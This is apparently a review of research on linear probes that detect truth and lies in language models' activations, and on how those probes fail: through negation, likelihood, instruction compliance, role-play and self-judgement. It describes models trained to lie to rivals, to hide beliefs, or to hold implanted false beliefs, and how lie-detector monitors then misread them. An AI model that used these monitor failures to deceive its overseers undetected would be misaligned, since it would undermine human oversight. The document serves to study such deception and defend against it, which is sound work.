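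The results only partly support this reasoning. When all the mathematics solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set. When all were incorrect, both methods did as well as on the balanced set or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising and do not explain. Models may represent some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave some variation for the methods to detect, but the same should be true of correct solutions.

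A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which does not use that training set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a direction learned from comparing numbers was fairly good at detecting malicious commands. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced data.

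The unsupervised methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data. In a post about the study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to salient distractors such as length. The dataset also has a shortcut, because a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A probe trained with correct labels could use the resulting difference in style, which would inflate the upper limit.

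**Impossible tasks.** The third test mixed the mathematics solutions with political value judgements, for example that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. These have no objective truth value, so a good method should give them scores between those of correct and incorrect solutions. Canavan and colleagues measure this by

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores for mathematics and X is an equal mixture of the mathematical and political scores. It is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the political scores all lie close to the average mathematical one.

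Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of those without correct labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the two sets of scores have the same average, a value below 60% means the political scores are at least 82% as spread out as the mathematical ones. CCS failed by learning to distinguish mathematics from politics, which is an easy pattern to find in such an artificial mixture. The bootstrapped prompt also failed, because it ended up treating politically liberal answers as correct.

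Neither approach worked reliably in all three tests. The study did not cover methods that fine-tune the model, and newer models may represent truth more saliently than Llama 3.1 does. The gap between the two model sizes on the malicious commands suggests this difference could matter.

### Salience in place of labels

The table compares these approaches on the example of the 1,000 statements. People are wrong about a fifth of the statements, and the activations are (aT, B), where B is again human belief. For contrast pairs made from these statements, PCA finds a direction that gives more weight to truth than to belief exactly when *a* exceeds 1. The other rows of the table use the difference of means.

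| Information used to fit the probe | Follows truth where people are wrong if |
|---|---|
| Labels that follow human belief | *a* > 1.29 |
| No labels, contrast pairs only | *a* > 1 |
| Correct labels, but only where people are right | *a* > 1 |
| Correct labels for all the statements | *a* > 0.77 |

Dropping the wrong labels helps when *a* is between 1 and 1.29, because the probe no longer fits the errors. When *a* is below 1, belief is the more salient feature, so the probe follows it even when fitted on contrast pairs or easy questions. Correct labels for the statements people get wrong would still help. With them, unregularised logistic regression would follow truth at any positive *a*.

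Without labels, a researcher also has trouble noticing when a probe fails. Canavan and colleagues give the example of a probe meant to detect an AI system breaking the law in ways people would not notice, so nobody could check the probe's outputs. The usual benchmark checks don't solve this, because what people believe about benchmark statements is mostly true. A few trusted labels for statements that people misjudge would expose a probe that tracks human belief instead of truth.

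## Truth probes that follow a correlate of truth

Even when every label is correct, a probe can follow a property that correlates with truth in the training data, such as whether a city and country match. Researchers have tested truth probes on conflict cases, where truth and the correlate disagree, and found some that respond to how likely a text is, to the word "not", to whether an answer obeys the prompt, or to which answer a task calls for.

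### Likely text

In the city sentences, truth correlates positively with the likelihood of the text when the sentences are affirmative and negatively when they are negated. The correlations are even stronger for sentences such as "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'", at 0.95 for the affirmative versions and −0.89 for the negated ones.

Marks and Tegmark tested whether truth probes merely detect likely text by training probes on likelihood alone. They had LLaMA-13B write 10,000 passages of nonfactual text and end each one with either its most likely next token or its 100th most likely. Probes trained to distinguish these endings were also accurate on the plain Spanish sentences, but they did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where true statements tend to be unlikely. The activations must therefore contain information about truth beyond how likely the text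 is, and a probe needs suitable training data to find it.

Likelihood was harder to separate from truth in experiments that changed the model's answers. Adding the difference of means between likely and unlikely endings to the activations of false Spanish statements closed 70% of the gap between answers to false and true statements in the 13-billion-parameter model, and 68% in the 70-billion-parameter model. The direction from the city sentences did no better on average, so the likelihood direction changed the answers about as much as a truth direction did, even though it classified truth poorly. The likelihood direction had a weaker effect in the opposite experiment, which tried to make the model treat true statements as false. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the correlation of 0.95 in the test sentences may explain the effect. If so, the aliasing that makes a probe's results misleading can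 do the same to the results of an experiment meant to check the probe.

### Negated statements

This problem first drew attention when truth probes failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a truth probe by Azaria and Mitchell, a small neural network trained on statements about topics such as animals, companies and inventions. At three late layers of LLaMA-30B, the probes classified scientific statements they had not seen with 81–83% accuracy. On negated scientific statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy fell to 37–41%. About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

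Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original versions of the facts to the training data, along with 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 53–60%. This could be largely because negated statements made up only about 3% of the training data. In the earlier model of the city sentences, the activation is *t*u + *a*v, where *t* is truth and *a* is whether the city and country match. If a share *q* of the statements is negated, the difference of means is proportional to u + (1 − 2q)v. At 3%, the matching term keeps more than 90% of its weight. Levinstein and Herrmann's probe was nonlinear, so the formula is only a guide.

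In Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, the same model appears in a form that covers several topics:

x ≈ μ + *t*u + *tp*v,

where μ is the average activation for the topic and *p* is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. They call u the general truth direction and v the polarity-sensitive one. They fitted both by least squares on LLaMA-3-8B and tested them on topics left out of the fit. The general direction was accurate on plain and negated statements, while the polarity-sensitive direction was accurate on plain statements and almost always wrong on negated ones.

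The model also predicts when a probe trained only on plain statements will fail. Since the class means differ by 2(u + v) for plain statements and 2(u − v) for negated ones, the probe's average scores for true and false negated statements differ by

4(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²).

If u is longer than v, the probe still works on negated statements. If they are equally long, true and false negated statements get the same average score. If v is longer, the probe tends to rank false negated statements above true ones.

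Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three cases at different depths of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. A logistic regression probe trained on plain city sentences separated true from false almost perfectly on new plain sentences from layer 4 onwards. Its AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues analysed, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

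Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B. The axes separating true from false in the plain and negated city sentences pointed in opposite directions in early layers, then became orthogonal, and finally aligned. They suggest that the model first computes something like "these two things are closely associated" and only later whether the whole sentence is true. This doesn't explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in late layers. Levinstein and Herrmann used a different model, a different kind of probe and messier statements, and nobody has established which of these caused the different result.

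Probes trained without labels can also learn something other than truth. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained contrast-consistent search on statements and their negations, its accuracy was 50–57%. At the final layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it was mostly detecting the word "not". The usual normalisation, which is meant to remove the difference between the two versions, did not prevent this.

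Adding more negated sentences can remove this correlate, but not every correlate of truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list others that would fit their original data equally well, such as being both true and easy to verify online. They argue that researchers cannot rule them all out with statements they can label reliably. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements have this limitation too.

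### True answers from a role-played character

Marks and Tegmark's study excludes conflict cases in which a model makes a false statement because the prompt asks for one. For example, they count the reply that Paris is in Egypt as compliance if the prompt asked for an incorrect answer. Anyone who uses a truth probe as a lie detector has to deal with such cases, because models follow instructions and play roles.

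von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built a dataset of 8,916 responses for this purpose. Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes–no questions twice. They answered once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a wizard from *Harry Potter* or a medieval physician. The prompt named the character without stating what to answer. Asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged, for example, the assistant called it real and the conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it on a secret set.

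The labels record whether each answer is factually correct. von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant consistently answered correctly, so truth and the model's usual judgement coincide throughout the dataset.

In this form of the dataset, however, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a character prompt, so a probe could get an AUROC of 1 just by recognising the prompt. As a control, von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe had to distinguish the answers themselves. For example, the conspiracy theorist's prompt precedes both the claim that the Moon landing was real and the claim that it was filmed on a set.

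The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes they tested. The last three columns come from separate tests described below.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared character prompt | Likelihood test | Character-belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
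| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired chat replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus answers that defy an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of a probe from Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, fell the most, from 0.901 to 0.328. This probe reads the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No" when the model is asked "Did you lie?" after answering. In the training data, the system prompt told the model to be honest or deceptive, so the prompt predicted the label perfectly. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both answers after the helpful-assistant prompt instead, the same probe reached 0.991. Its scores therefore depend heavily on how an answer relates to the prompt. Both controls insert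 answers the model did not give in that context, so the insertion cannot explain the fall.

Cooney had already found that the method worked on lies induced by a prompt, and that all the detectors in the study improved with more capable models. But on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and lie about them, every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse, although performance fell least for the follow-up question.

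### Likelihood, character beliefs and compliance

Under the shared prompt, the true answer is usually less likely than the character's answer, conflicts with the character's beliefs and departs from the assigned role. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate test for each of these correlates, in which every true answer has the property in question.

In the likelihood test, the prompt describes a quiz that gives points for wrong answers and includes many rounds in which the model has answered wrongly. By the final round, the model assigned a higher probability to the wrong answer in every pair. The character-belief test introduces someone like Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, and tells the model that its reply may agree or disagree with her. The compliance test asks for a sum in a particular format. For example, it asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offers the candidates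 "(13)" and "[11]", so only the wrong answer follows the instruction. Other examples ask for round brackets, so the type of bracket alone does not show which answer complies.

On Llama, every earlier probe scored below chance on the compliance test, except one that was already inverted on the original dataset. For some probes, the training data could explain this. One probe was trained on true facts placed after instructions to be honest or dishonest. Stating a true fact complies with the first instruction and violates the second, so the labels "honest" and "dishonest" also track compliance. Similarly, when a user asks the model to state a fact, only a true statement complies. But a probe trained on statements without any instruction scored even lower, at 0.070. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may itself link dishonesty with disobedience in their activations.

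Compliance explains the failures on role-played characters less well than these scores suggest. The probe trained on paired chat replies had the lowest compliance score in the table, 0.032, but the best result of any earlier probe under the shared prompt. On Gemma 4 the follow-up probe showed the reverse pattern, scoring at least 0.99 on all three tests but only 0.171 under the shared prompt. Five of the nine earlier probes were also above chance on compliance in that model. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they have probably not found all the confounding properties.

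To remedy this, they added conflict cases to the training data. The new probe is trained on plain statements, negated statements, and questions where the system prompt demands the wrong answer, for example "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The training set contains both "Yes" and "No" as replies, labelled for factual correctness. In a third of the data, following the instruction therefore means giving a false reply. Compliance and truth are still positively correlated overall, but a probe that followed compliance would get that third wrong.

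On Llama, adding these questions raised the AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976 under the shared prompt and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test. The gain comes largely from the conflict cases, because a version that left out the new topic introduced with them did equally well. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance mainly confirm that training removed the correlates it targeted. The rise from 0.791 to 1.000 on the character-belief test is stronger evidence, because the training data included no characters with private beliefs.

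The researchers had earlier raised the score of the original probe on bare statements from 0.607 under the shared prompt to 0.898 by training and testing it on the token that marks the end of the model's turn instead of the statement's final token. Comparisons of truth probes therefore have to separate the effect of the training data from the effect of which token the probe reads.

The new probe did worst on fictional characters, scoring 0.693 for the wizard on Gemma 3, perhaps because the model's training data contains so much about these worlds. On Gemma 3 under the shared prompt, the probe trained on paired chat replies had a higher average score (0.934 versus 0.900). The tests covered only single-turn conversations and models of up to 70 billion parameters. The true answers also came from a neutral assistant and the false ones from a character, so they differ in style even under the shared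 prompt. A classifier given only the text could measure this difference.

### The answer a task prescribes

A probe's very low score on a deceptive model does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a small game. The system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should give the true bit if an ally asks and the other bit if a rival asks.

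| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

In the main version, the model replies with a letter, and each prompt sets anew which letters mean 0 and 1, so that no letter consistently stands for either answer.

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every trial, so training a probe on either label gives exactly the same probe. On rival trials the labels are opposites. Take any pair of rival trials with different true bits. If the probe ranks them correctly for the true bit, it ranks them wrongly for the prescribed answer, and vice versa. A tie counts as half for both. Hence

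AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1.

A score near 0 for truth means a score near 1 for the prescribed answer. This follows from the labels alone, regardless of what the model represents.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, across three training runs. Probes trained on ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same held-out activations, so the activations still contained the true bit in a linearly readable form.

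As Jayabahu points out, the game resembles the problem with negation: the asker's role corresponds to the word "not", and the prescribed answer to the polarity-sensitive direction. By the earlier formula, a difference-of-means probe trained on ally trials inverts on rival trials when the network represents the prescribed answer more strongly than the true bit. The trouble with negation arose in early layers, but in this game the ally-trained probes decoded the true bit correctly in some earlier layers and inverted in later ones, much like some of the probes on Mallen and colleagues' quirky models.

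The comparison between 0.006 and 1.000 does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the mixed training set, which included rival trials with truth labels, was also larger (700 examples, against about 350 in the ally set). More ally trials alone could not have shown which label the probe should follow, but the size of the effect remains unknown without an experiment that uses equal numbers of examples. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

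The prompt states the secret bit, so the successful probe may just read a retained copy of it. Jayabahu therefore tried a version where the model has to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and later reached 1.000, which makes simple copying unlikely. But the models in this version lied on only some of the rival trials, so it did not reproduce the main experiment's near-zero score.

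Aliasing also doesn't always produce an inverted probe. Two other reward-trained models learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. Probes trained on ally trials in these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit on rival trials. The training labels are compatible with both outcomes. In the models that always lie, the experiment cannot show whether the probe follows the answer the task prescribes or the answer the model gives.

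### Refitting a probe for each condition

The same ambiguity affects comparisons between prompts or between versions of a model. A researcher could train a new probe for each condition or use one fixed probe for all of them. Jayabahu compared these approaches on Llama-3.1-8B, varying the wording of an instruction to deceive rivals and leaving the model's weights unchanged.

Probes refitted for each of 14 wordings had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single frozen probe, trained with another wording, ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were perfect on held-out ally trials. Two wordings led to almost the same rate of deception, about 80%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

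The frozen probe suggests that the wordings mostly changed what the refitted probes learned, rather than how the model represents truth. When several directions fit the ally trials perfectly, a small change in the activations can change which one the training procedure selects. A researcher who looked only at the refitted probes might therefore conclude that some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth.

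A frozen probe can score poorly on a new task even when the information is present. A mixed probe trained on prompts that stated the bit fell to 0.282 on one model when the bit had to be inferred, while probes refitted for that task reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes before treating a difference in scores as a change in what the model represents.

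### Transfer between kinds of truth

Despite these failures, some probes transfer well. Marks and Tegmark trained probes only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the corresponding "smaller than" statements. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these probes classified statements about Spanish translations with more than 95% accuracy. The datasets share no subject matter, and no obvious surface feature would explain the result. Bürger and colleagues found that in LLaMA-3-8B, true and false number comparisons separate along the general truth direction but not the polarity-sensitive one, which may partly explain the transfer.

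*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes on many datasets to try to make them transfer more broadly. According to a summary in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly to new tasks. In the hardest setting, which held out entire types of task, a difference-of-means probe beat two baselines on seven of the eight test datasets. Diverse data helps in the same way as negated sentences, because something that correlates with truth in one dataset may be uncorrelated or negatively correlated with it in another.

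Other results suggest that different tasks have different directions. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found directions for correct answers on three question sets in five models. The cosine similarity between directions from different question sets never exceeded 0.31 and was usually within 0.17 of zero. Even so, the direction from a set of science questions transferred to TruthfulQA in three of the models, improving accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points compared with the model's own answer probabilities. In some other cases it made accuracy worse.

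Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right, because a network can contain general and domain-specific truth directions at once. They tested statements that were true by definition, by logic, empirically, ethically or within a work of fiction. They also built two datasets of lies. In one, a model changes its answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the model is prompted to play a dishonest person, and true statements count as lies because they violate the user's expectations.

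On Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the others, but their AUROCs on the two datasets of lies were only about 0.55. A probe trained on all the data did well on every dataset. So when a probe fails to transfer from one dataset to another, the two may still share a direction that training on the first did not find.

They also explain why ordinary cosine similarity predicts transfer poorly. Activations vary mostly along a small number of directions, and two probes can differ greatly along the rest without scoring any example differently. Their alternative weights the comparison by the covariance Σ of the test activations:

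w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. It equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain is almost always right there, so other probes should do well to the extent that they agree with it. The measure cannot predict performance in a new domain without labels from that domain to train the second probe.

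Joint training could also succeed without a single concept of truth, which weakens its success as evidence for one. If each domain had its own direction and the directions did not interfere, their sum would work in every domain. Ying and colleagues suggest this possibility to explain the results of an experiment in which they added directions to a smaller model's activations. Most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly reduced it.

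They used iterative nullspace projection to show that general and domain-specific directions both exist. Applying it to all the domains together gave several orthogonal directions that each worked across domains. After removing these and others that some of the domains shared, they could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in the rest. This supports their claim that both kinds of information coexist, though it doesn't show which the model uses.

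The two datasets of lies also raise doubts about what the joint probe measures. A model that changes its answer after hearing from an expert may be deferring to the expert, and then "lie" would be the wrong label. When the model plays a dishonest person, Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie, while von Klinski and colleagues count true statements by role-played characters as honest. A probe that succeeds under Ying and colleagues' labels has to rank false statements above true ones in that dataset, so the direction that works in all their domains cannot be a direction for literal truth.

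## When labels describe the world and the question is what the model believes

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so a lie detector has to be based on what the model believes. Truth labels are a poor substitute for the model's beliefs when it never learned a fact or learned the wrong one.

### A third label for ignorance

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad start from a definition. A model's training leaves it with some body of knowledge K, which gives each statement φ a degree of support. For chosen thresholds ζ and ξ, the statement is

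- *true* for the model if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ,
- *false* for the model if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ,
- *neither* if both probabilities fall short.

With both thresholds at 0.8, the claim that Bissau is in Congo is "neither" for a model that gives it a 50% probability and "true" for a model that has wrongly learned that the city is there. The factual label, "false", doesn't match what either model believes. Researchers still train ordinary truth probes on factual labels, and so assume that the model's own labels have the same distribution. They can seldom check this assumption because they rarely know what text the model was trained on.

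A probe's score measures distance from a decision boundary, and passing it through a sigmoid does not make it a degree of belief. A score of 0.5 after the sigmoid could mean that the model is unsure, or that the probe cannot tell true from false at that layer.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also object to reading only the last token and to placing true and false at opposite ends of one axis. Their own method, sAwMIL, drops both assumptions. It treats a statement as a bag of token activations with one label for the whole bag, and trains in three stages:

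1. Fit a linear classifier (a support vector machine) so that at least one token in every positive bag scores high.
2. Mark the highest-scoring tokens as positive, but only where they complete the claim, like "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". Mark all the others as negative.
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the tokens with these new labels.

The procedure runs three times, to separate true, false and neither in turn from the other two labels, and a softmax combines the scores. Conformal prediction, a calibration step on held-out examples, then converts the combined scores into a set of labels that contains the dataset's label with a chosen probability. A set with only one label counts as a confident prediction.

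Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested this on 16 open models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters, with statements about cities, drugs and word meanings. They used conformal prediction with the older two-way probes too, so that these could abstain, but the probes still confidently classified many statements about invented things as true or false. sAwMIL transferred best between datasets. Its "true" direction also had the largest specific effect when added to activations, measured as the difference between the effect on the correct ending of a sentence and the effect on a random ending. This difference was 0.44 residual standard deviations for sAwMIL, 0.41 for the direction of Bürger and colleagues, which transferred less well, and 0.16 for the difference of means.

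The "true" and "false" directions were far from exact opposites, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically. I would put less weight on this result, because training a probe to separate each class from the other two can produce such directions even if the model represents truth and falsehood symmetrically.

Suppose that recognisable names add a vector k to the activation and that truth adds or subtracts u, with k and u orthogonal and equally long. True statements then sit at k + u, false ones at k − u and invented ones at 0. If the classes are equal in size, the difference of means is 1.5u + 0.5k for "true against the rest" and −1.5u + 0.5k for "false against the rest". The cosine similarity between these two directions is −0.8, although truth and falsehood are exact opposites in this example. If k were three times as long as u, the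 cosine similarity would be 0.

The larger limitation is that sAwMIL still learns from labels about the world. If a model believes that Bissau is in Congo, the training data labels that sentence false anyway, and the conformal guarantee applies to that label, not to the model's belief. The third label, "neither", lets a probe mark statements the model knows nothing about, but it doesn't help with facts the model has learned wrongly. The "neither" examples are all statements about made-up things such as Staakess, so a classifier could identify them by detecting unfamiliar words. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these stand-ins need further validation.

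### Asking the model about its own answers

Evidence about mistaken beliefs has to come from the model. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) asked each model whether it believed the answer it had just given. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about which actor played a part in a film. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each. In a separate turn, Lu then asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and used the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as its self-judgement. Lu took the activations at the last token of the answer, before the model had seen this question.

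Crossing correctness with self-judgement gives four groups, shown here with the counts for two of the eight combinations of model and subject.

| Group | Answer | Self-judgement | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | Right | 2,139 | 927 |
| B | Right | Wrong | 168 | 1,853 |
| C | Wrong | Right | 1,719 | 293 |
| D | Wrong | Wrong | 588 | 2,487 |

B and C are the conflict cases. A probe for correctness should rank B above C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

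Write μ for a group's mean activation. Lu defines a self-judgement direction, which averages the effect of endorsement over right and wrong answers, and a correctness direction, which averages the effect of being right over endorsed and rejected ones:

W_self = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)],

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)].

The two directions sum to μ_A − μ_D, the contrast between answers that are right and endorsed and answers that are wrong and rejected. A researcher who trains only on cases where the model judges its own answers correctly therefore gets both directions with equal weight.

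The usual contrast, all right answers minus all wrong ones, splits a little differently. If correctness and self-judgement have additive effects on the activation, it equals

W_correct + (p − q) W_self,

where p is the share of right answers that the model endorses and q the share of wrong ones. The better a model judges its own answers, the more self-judgement enters a probe trained on correctness. In Lu's data, p − q runs from 0.10 to 0.51.

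Lu fitted the directions on one subject and tested them on the conflict cases of the other, averaging over the middle and later layers. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Usual contrast, for self-judgement | Self-judgement direction, for self-judgement | Correctness direction, for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
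| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

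In all eight tests, the usual contrast followed self-judgement, although Lu fitted it using only correctness labels. The pattern also held on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on the two-choice TruthfulQA, where the self-judgement direction scored 0.544 to 0.823 and the correctness direction 0.206 to 0.487. The gap between the two directions remained in all eight tests between mathematics and films after controls for the likelihood and length of the answers.

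The formula explains only part of this. OLMo's mathematics answers have the smallest p − q, 0.10, but the contrast fitted on them followed self-judgement most strongly. The problem there was the correctness direction itself, which had an AUROC of 0.167. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no judgement doesn't record how firmly a model endorses an answer. If a model endorses right answers more firmly than the wrong ones it also endorses, the difference between groups A and C still contains some self-judgement, and so does W_correct.

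The activations still contained some information about correctness. When Lu fitted and tested within one subject, the correctness direction reached 0.693 for Llama on mathematics, though it was below 0.5 in the other seven cases. Among answers to the same question, over all four groups, its scores rose with correctness but rose more with self-judgement. Lu tested only differences of means, so a nonlinear probe, or one trained on many conflict cases, might do better.

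The sample is narrow because Lu kept a pair of answers only if the model gave "Yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both. Llama gave usable right and wrong answers to 3,682 of 17,856 film questions, and 2,780 pairs passed the confidence rule. For OLMo on mathematics, 362 pairs remained from 5,549 questions. The counts therefore cannot be used to estimate how common conflict cases are in ordinary use.

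These results are discouraging for measuring truth but more encouraging for measuring belief, since a belief probe should score a mistaken but endorsed answer highly. The encouraging reading assumes that self-judgement is belief, and the counts give some reason to doubt that. Llama rejected 78% of its retained film answers, including two thirds of the right ones, while Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its mathematics answers. The label may partly record a general readiness to answer "Yes". Lu notes that the signal could reflect endorsement or commitment as well as a check on correctness.

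### Beliefs implanted by training

A researcher can also try to choose what a model believes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tried this with synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes tens of thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where some false claim is true, and the target model trains on them together with ordinary web text. If the training works, the researcher knows both that the claim is false and that the model believes it.

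The claims came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before it ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

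Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the edited Llama 3.3 70B's activations for 200 general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted a belief as implanted when the probe classified both the false claim as true and the original fact as false. This happened at a high rate for most claims, but much less often for the egregious ones. A probe trained on truth labels therefore tracked the implanted belief rather than the truth, provided that the labels came from questions where the model's beliefs were probably true.

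Slocum and colleagues got a different result from a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained probes to separate true from false on all but one of the 60 topics. When tested on the remaining topic, the probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed all the false events dated after the end of the training data and three of the five dated before it.

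The labels explain much of the difference between the two tests. In the stricter test, the labels marked implanted falsehoods as false, so training rewarded the probe for using any trace that implantation leaves. Slocum and colleagues warn that such a trace need not mean the model disbelieves the claim. Some of the features their probe used respond to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contain more words of surprise than ordinary web text. The true implanted claims help control for this, but they cannot remove every difference between documents about true things and documents about false ones.

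The models' behaviour mostly matched the standard probe's results. Models with implanted beliefs used them in code and rough estimates, and kept most of them through four turns of argument with another model. Beliefs in the egregious claims were less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

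When Slocum and colleagues only stated a claim in a persuasive system prompt, the standard probe also classified it as true in most cases, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Either the prompt produced a real but shallow belief, or the probe was partly detecting whether the context presented the claim as true.

Sturgeon and colleagues found another kind of disagreement. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on a written description of each historical character's outlook. The model then defended the character's false beliefs in 62% of challenges, and the probe's truth scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12 on a scale from false (0) to true (1). Fine-tuning that makes a model broadly malicious had a larger effect on scores, 0.28 for false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, but led to a slightly lower rate of defence, 56%. The statements differed between the experiments,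 so the comparison is rough. Still, the probe and the challenges would rank the two kinds of training differently by how deeply they change beliefs.

### Labels for lies

If a model believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest but mistaken when it answers "Sydney", and it is lying when it answers "Canberra" to mislead, even though that answer is correct. A dataset that labels false answers as lies and true answers as honest mislabels both cases. These errors are systematic because they occur exactly where the model's beliefs are mistaken.

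Researchers often avoid this by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting, as von Klinski and colleagues did. This makes the labels much more likely to identify lying correctly, but it also removes cases like Sydney, the only ones that could separate truth from belief.

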